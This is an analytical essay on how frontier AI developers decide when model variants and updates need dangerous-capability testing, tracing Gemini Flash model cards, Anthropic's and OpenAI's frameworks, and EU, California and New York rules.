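A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, observed that the new text contains very little about the tests, so readers have to judge them from system cards. Readers cannot do this for an update that has no card. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

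Google DeepMind replaced its aims of testing at 6x compute and three-month intervals with a rule based on releases. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, it assesses a new frontier model for severe risks when it first releases the model outside the company. It also assesses a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

Version 3.1 is more precise about updates but narrower in one respect. Google DeepMind now checks for material changes after each round of post-training, comparing the model with the last version that had a full assessment. This solves the baseline problem because small changes across several updates are counted together. The check draws on the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and Google may add light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. A material improvement now leads to a full assessment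 only if Google also believes it could undermine the earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google sets no numerical threshold for either condition. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Whether the triggers catch a small model depends on what counts as frontier. Google's glossary includes models whose reasoning and agentic abilities are near or above those of its other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash would very probably have met that standard in December 2024, when it outscored Gemini 1.5 Pro on most benchmarks. Its experimental label would not have exempted it, because version 3.1 exempts only low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. A Flash model much less capable than the current Pro would probably fall outside the definition,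 and Google says only that it "may" check such models.

Anthropic made the largest change. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, it promised a Risk Report covering all its publicly available models every three to six months, rather than with each release. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, it must publish a separate discussion of how that model changes the analysis. The time limit now applies to a public document, which outsiders can check more easily than an internal round of tests.

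This rule includes small models and updates. The report must document evaluations of the capabilities and behaviour of every model in scope, and their results. But Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and justify the groupings, so a variant may appear in a report without its own full set of tests. Anthropic has recently done more than this minimum; for example, it tested Claude Haiku 5.5 separately and gave it its own system card.

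Later revisions loosened the timing slightly. Since July 2026, a Risk Report has only had to cover models available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic used the full six-month interval between reports, a model released just after that date could go about seven months before a Risk Report covered it.

The current policy also changes the baseline for the separate discussions. In February, Anthropic compared a new model with those in its latest Risk Report. It now compares the model with all those whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. If Anthropic released the three invented updates of 1.8x between two Risk Reports and published a short analysis with each, each update would count as only 1.8x ahead of the last analysed model. Probably none would be "significantly more capable", a term the policy does not define. This would matter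 little if the analyses contained fresh test results. But if Anthropic only argued in each one that the new model was slightly better than the last, growth of 5.83x could go untested until the next Risk Report.

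## When one model's test results can stand in for another's

A developer that has not tested a variant for dangerous capabilities can still argue that it is safe by pointing to a model that it has tested. OpenAI hinted at this argument when it launched GPT-4o mini, and Google DeepMind has spelled it out in several model cards since December 2025. A trigger only shows whether the developer's own rules called for a test. An argument from another model's results can be real evidence about risk, if these four premises hold:

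- The variant is no more capable than the reference model in any area that matters for severe risk.
- The developer tested the reference model well, and the model fell below the danger thresholds.
- The variant's safeguards are no weaker, and its users cannot do more with it.
- The reference model's results are public.

Publishing the results does not make the variant any safer, but without them nobody outside the company can check the argument.

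### What would support each premise

The claim about relative capability is the easiest to get wrong, because neither a model's size nor its general benchmark scores are enough to establish it, as o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. The most direct evidence would come from running a short set of automated tests in hacking, biology and autonomy on versions of both models that do not refuse, with the same tools and number of attempts.

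The test set has to be large enough to measure the difference between the models reliably. Suppose it has 40 hacking challenges, of which the reference model solves 20 and the variant 17. The variant is 7.5 percentage points behind, but the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so the variant could easily be better at hacking. With 400 challenges and the same percentages, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, and the gap is less likely to be due to chance. Comparing the models challenge by challenge usually reduces the standard error further.

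A developer may also concede that the variant is slightly more capable than the reference model but argue that the difference is too small to matter. The variant is safe only if its lead is smaller than the gap between the reference model and the danger threshold, so a reader needs to know how large that gap was. If the variant is weaker in every relevant area, the reader only needs to know that the reference model was below the threshold.

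Tests of the reference model can understate its abilities because testers may fail to draw them out, or users may later find better tools and prompts. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document on its legal duties, OpenAI treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. The same uncertainty applies to a variant whose score matches the reference model's. A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin for error and retesting the reference model when better methods appear.

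Safeguards matter most when the reference model was acceptable only because of them. Access always matters, because fine-tuning and new tools can change what a model can do, and a low price can make large-scale misuse practical. A developer can support the premise that the two models have comparable safeguards and access by publishing refusal rates for both and listing what customers can do only with the variant.

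If a developer publishes the reference model's test results weeks after releasing the variant, early customers have to trust the claim that those results also apply to the variant. If it publishes only that the reference model passed, readers don't learn the margin, which they need when the variant is slightly stronger.

### How the 2024 releases would have done

Of the 2024 variants, only GPT-4o mini was released with anything close to this argument, and OpenAI based it on shared safeguards rather than relative capability. The table shows how well the argument would have worked for each variant if its developer had used the most plausible reference model. It leaves out o1-mini and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because their developers reported testing those models directly.

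| Variant | Reference model | Was the variant no more capable? | Was the reference model tested and below the thresholds? | Were safeguards and access no weaker? | Were the reference results public at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Probably, but no direct comparison | Yes | Same methods, no figures; much cheaper, and open to fine-tuning within days | No, they came 21 days later |
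| GPT-4o updates | Original GPT-4o | Doubtful by January 2025 | Yes | Mostly no figures | Yes, from 8 August 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Probably, judging by general benchmarks | Yes, according to Anthropic | Refused slightly less often, but could not read images | Only in words |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No, it was ahead on most benchmarks | Yes, but in an earlier version | Gained the use of tools | Yes |

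The case for relying on another model's test results is strongest for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemini 2.0 Flash needed its own tests, at least in hacking and autonomy, because no earlier Google model with published results was clearly more capable.

### Gemini 3 Flash and its argument from Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) contains the clearest written version of the argument, in about 100 words. Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached none of the critical capability levels. Because Gemini 3 Flash was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", Google relied on Pro's results and judged Flash acceptable for release. The card links to the full report on Pro, published the month before.

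Google's disclosure for Gemini 3 Flash is much better than anything it published for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It identifies the reference model, states the comparison and tells readers where to find more information. However, Google did not report any dangerous-capability scores for Gemini 3 Flash or explain how it had established that the model was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro. That claim also had at least one exception, since Google's launch announcement reported that Flash scored 78% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, slightly ahead of Pro. A small lead on one test does not make Flash more dangerous, but programming is closely related to hacking and autonomy, the two areas where a direct comparison would have been most useful.

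Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results from two sets of hacking challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set, but none of the 13 in the newer set from start to finish. It met Google's alert threshold for hacking. It also solved 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness (whether a model understands its own circumstances, such as how its overseers monitor it) and 1 of 4 tests of stealth.

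Google also used another model's results in this report. It ran its full set of tests for CBRN weapons on an earlier version of Pro. General capability tests then showed no material change in the final version, and Google ran a few extra CBRN tests on it as a precaution. This is a good approach to an update, because the developer does the most demanding testing once and then briefly checks the new version directly. Outside testers also had access to the earlier version. Google took preliminary evidence on practical laboratory work from an outside trial whose models included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash significantly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro on general benchmarks, so that trial is only weak evidence about Flash.

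### From "less capable" to "no material increase"

Google released further Flash models every few months in early 2026, then every few weeks. The table lists each model's date in Google DeepMind's index of model cards and the tests that its card reports.

| Model | Date of card | Whose results Google relied on | Google's reason | Dangerous-capability testing of the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
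| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Less capable | None reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less capable | None reported |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No material increase in relevant areas | Hacking, verdict only |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No material increase in relevant areas | Hacking, verdict only |
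| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | Its own | Not needed | All areas, findings in words |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | No material increase in relevant areas | None described |

The argument for relying on another model's test results is strongest for the smallest model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes a cheap model for jobs such as translation and classification. Google compared it with Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which reasons for longer before answering. Few people would expect Flash-Lite to be better than that system at designing weapons.

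By May, Google no longer called Flash less capable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) acknowledged that the model "excels at agents and coding" but reported no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance over 3.1 Pro that mattered for severe risks. Both descriptions were incomplete because the test results were mixed. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the web version of the card, gives Flash 72.1% and 3.1 Pro 77.1%. On DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, Flash scored 37% and 3.1 Pro 12%.

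Gemini 3.6 Flash went further ahead. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) includes scores for both the new model and the reference model:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied programming tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| Long software engineering tasks (DeepSWE) | 12% | 37% | 49% |
| Programming through a command line (Terminal-bench 2.1) | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.0% |
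| Machine-learning engineering (MLE-Bench) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 76.2% | 78.4% | 83.0% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every capability test in the card that has scores for both. Google still wrote that the newer model showed no material increase in the areas its safety framework covers. One of those areas is machine learning research and development, where an increase of half on MLE-Bench at least needs an explanation. Google may have had a good explanation, since MLE-Bench tests engineering, while the critical level for automation requires a model to do the work of a whole research team. But the card does not include this reasoning or any results from Google's own tests in the area.

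Google tested both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash for hacking ability because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold. It found both below the critical level but gave no scores.

### Where the references lead

For actual dangerous-capability results, readers of the 3.5 or 3.6 Flash card have to go to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which has a table of findings by area. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 on a set of machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is the level of a human reference solution, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In Deep Think mode, it almost always passed three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had passed consistently. In the manipulation tests, its odds of changing someone's beliefs were up to 3.6 times those of a comparison without AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Google placed the model below the alert threshold in all of these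 areas.

For hacking, the card says that 3.1 Pro was better than Gemini 3 Pro and still below the critical level, but it gives no number. The nearest figures are in the report on Gemini 3 Pro, a weaker model. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that Google had run the framework tests but published only a short summary. The public argument for 3.6 Flash on hacking therefore rests on two unpublished results, its own and 3.1 Pro's.

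The 3.1 Pro card also gives Google's general reason for relying on earlier tests. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. Google calls this a "safety buffer". The assumption is sensible as long as progress between rounds is smaller than the gap between the two levels. But it applies only in areas where the reference model is below the alert threshold, and Gemini models had been above it in hacking since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google therefore needed its extra hacking tests for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash to support its argument.

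Google compared both Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash with 3.1 Pro, the last model it had fully assessed. Because the reference model stayed the same, small gains could not accumulate unnoticed from one Flash model to the next. Readers must trace other information, such as the architecture or training data of Gemini 3.8 Flash, through the model cards for 3.7, 3.6, 3.5 and 3 Flash to the card for Gemini 3 Pro.

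### Gemini 3.7 Flash breaks the chain

In August 2026 Google gave a Flash model its own full assessment. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model reached no critical capability level. It also reached no tracked capability level, a lower level that Google introduced in April 2026 for significant but less than severe harm. But it reached the alert thresholds for hacking and CBRN weapons.

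The CBRN finding is more striking because 3.1 Pro had been below that alert threshold in February. Expert testers found that 3.7 Flash gave a modest advantage over searching the web. Some got accurate, usable information for every stage of both weapons scenarios. Google judged the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

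Google had written 23 days earlier that 3.6 Flash, the model it built 3.7 Flash on, showed no material increase over 3.1 Pro in the relevant areas. Both findings could be right. 3.7 Flash improved on biology tests, for instance from 76.1% to 82.1% on LABBench2, which covers real research tasks. Google had also revised its framework in April, so the two models may not have faced the same alert threshold. Alternatively, 3.6 Flash may have already moved closer to the threshold, and Google's lighter check missed it. CBRN scores for 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash from the same tests would show which explanation is right.

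The August results make it very unlikely that 3.6 Flash had crossed a critical level, because 3.7 is stronger and stayed below all of them. But customers who started using 3.6 Flash in July did not have this evidence. Google also released the card for 3.7 before the full report, which it had promised to publish "shortly" in an earlier version of the card.

Three weeks later, Google went back to relying on another model's test results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports no material increase in capability over 3.7 Flash in any area the framework covers. 3.7 Flash was a better reference model than 3.1 Pro had been for 3.6 Flash, because it was recent, closely related and fully assessed. However, it had reached the alert threshold in two areas, so Google could not rely on the safety buffer in either. The card mentions "assessments" but describes no extra tests for hacking or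 CBRN weapons.

Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, makes the omission harder to understand because it credits 3.8 Flash's significant gains in coding and reasoning partly to "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity". The two models share the same core. Google said that for the Cyber version it prioritized fixing flaws over offensive skills such as exploiting them, which could explain why attackers would gain little. But finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and Google reported that the Cyber version found a critical vulnerability in under two hours, when such work usually takes months. A hacking score for 3.8 Flash next to that of 3.7 Flash would have addressed whether the newer model was better at hacking.

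The Cyber version also has different safeguards from the public model. Google loosened its restrictions on cybersecurity requests and, to compensate, offered it only to vetted defenders. That is reasonable, but the public model's test results cannot fully stand in for tests of this version, because its risk depends on how well Google vets users. Google DeepMind's index lists no separate model card for it. Bankston had warned in 2025 that Google's reporting plans might leave out versions fine-tuned for cybersecurity.

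The next generation began with direct evidence in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which came out in October and covered CBRN weapons, hacking and independent outside testing. On 18 November, Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) announced a cheaper model with "frontier-level intelligence". Five days later, the index had a card for Argon but not for Neon.

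### What the law requires for a variant

In 2024, no law required developers to publish an argument that one model's test results could stand in for another's. Rules in the European Union, California and New York now cover some model variants.

| Rule | What a developer must do for a covered variant | Would it cover a model like GPT-4o mini? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter (July 2025) | File a model report with the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where needed, unless the variant is "similarly safe or safer" | Uncertain, because OpenAI has not published the training compute |
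| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a transparency report for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Almost certainly not |
| New York's RAISE Act (in effect from 1 January 2027) | Meet duties modelled largely on California's | Almost certainly not |

The European code deals most directly with the argument that one model's test results can stand in for another's. It is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if a developer used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. That total includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but not the computation used to train the larger model that produced the data. A model distilled from a larger one can therefore fall below the threshold even if the larger model is far above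 it.

If a model is covered, the developer can compare it with a "safe reference model". The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment itself, with an acceptable result. The variant then counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk under three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the variant to cause that kind of harm.
- The variant scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
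- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, safeguards or access that would increase the risk.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. These conditions closely match the premises about capability, testing and safeguards, and require the short comparison that was missing for GPT-4o mini. To meet them with 3.1 Pro as the reference model, Google would also need to explain why 3.6 Flash's large lead on software tasks was irrelevant to hacking.

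However, the code does not require a developer to publish a summary of its model report for a similarly safe or safer model. For a variant like GPT-4o mini, the AI Office might receive a sound argument that customers and researchers never see.

The same status also reduces later reporting. In its account of the code, OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model is similarly safe or safer, if its capabilities have not materially changed, or if a stronger model is due within a month. Outside that schedule, OpenAI will update a report when something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk, such as a large gain from further post-training. It also says it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

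California's law has stronger publication requirements than the European one but covers fewer models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. An argument based on another model's tests might satisfy this requirement, since the law does not require new tests for each model.

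Because California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on top of the original training, an update to a covered model is always above the compute threshold. Whether the update needs a new report depends on whether it "substantially" modifies the model, and the law leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under the California law, but its specific criteria for updating a report apply to models subject to the EU's Act. It gives no separate test for substantial modification under California's law.

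The law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations excludes GPT-4o mini. Outside estimates put even GPT-4o below that threshold, and the mini was almost certainly smaller. A new mini model could also be excluded, however capable it was, because the calculation doesn't count the compute used to train any larger model it learned from.

New York's legislature tried to close this gap with the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, which has no distillation clause. The clause would not have covered GPT-4o mini either, because GPT-4o itself was probably too small to count as a frontier model. It could cover small models distilled from the much larger flagships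 of 2026.

### A full report or a short justification

The developers argue that thorough tests take too much time and work for every release to get a full report, the same argument they make for triggers. Google released three Flash models in six weeks in the summer of 2026. If each had needed a full round of tests, at about a month apiece, Google would have had to release them more slowly or test them less thoroughly. Trials with human participants are the hardest to repeat, and they also come closest to measuring real harm. Repeating them for a model that is clearly weaker than one already tested would use up experts' time and very probably produce the same result.

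The case for relying on a reference model's results is convincing for a model like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but much less so for 3.6 Flash, which scored higher than its reference model on software tasks. The cost of human trials also doesn't justify withholding the scores of automated tests that Google had already run.

Critics have mostly asked for clear documentation at release rather than a full new round of tests. In 2025 their complaints covered Meta as well as Google. Fortune reported that experts had criticised Meta's card for Llama 4, which was about as short as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A minimal justification for relying on another model's results would name that model, link to its results, give both models' scores on a few relevant automated tests and mention any difference in safeguards or access. The reasoning can fit in a paragraph, as it does in the Gemini 3 Flash card,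 and the scores in a small table.

Where the details are sensitive, as with biological weapons, companies could report the variant's score relative to the reference model's without publishing the questions. They could also describe the findings in words, as Google did for 3.7 Flash, though that makes small changes between versions harder to see.

Google's framework does not require it to publish the explanations in the Flash model cards, so Google could drop them without breaching it. Under the framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk that safeguards have not dealt with, and it may also tell other organisations.

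A short justification can also become boilerplate. Google used almost the same sentences for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, although 3.5 Flash led 3.1 Pro by 7 percentage points in machine-learning engineering and 3.6 Flash led it by 21. If Google had included even one relevant score in that passage, it would have had to update the text for the new model.
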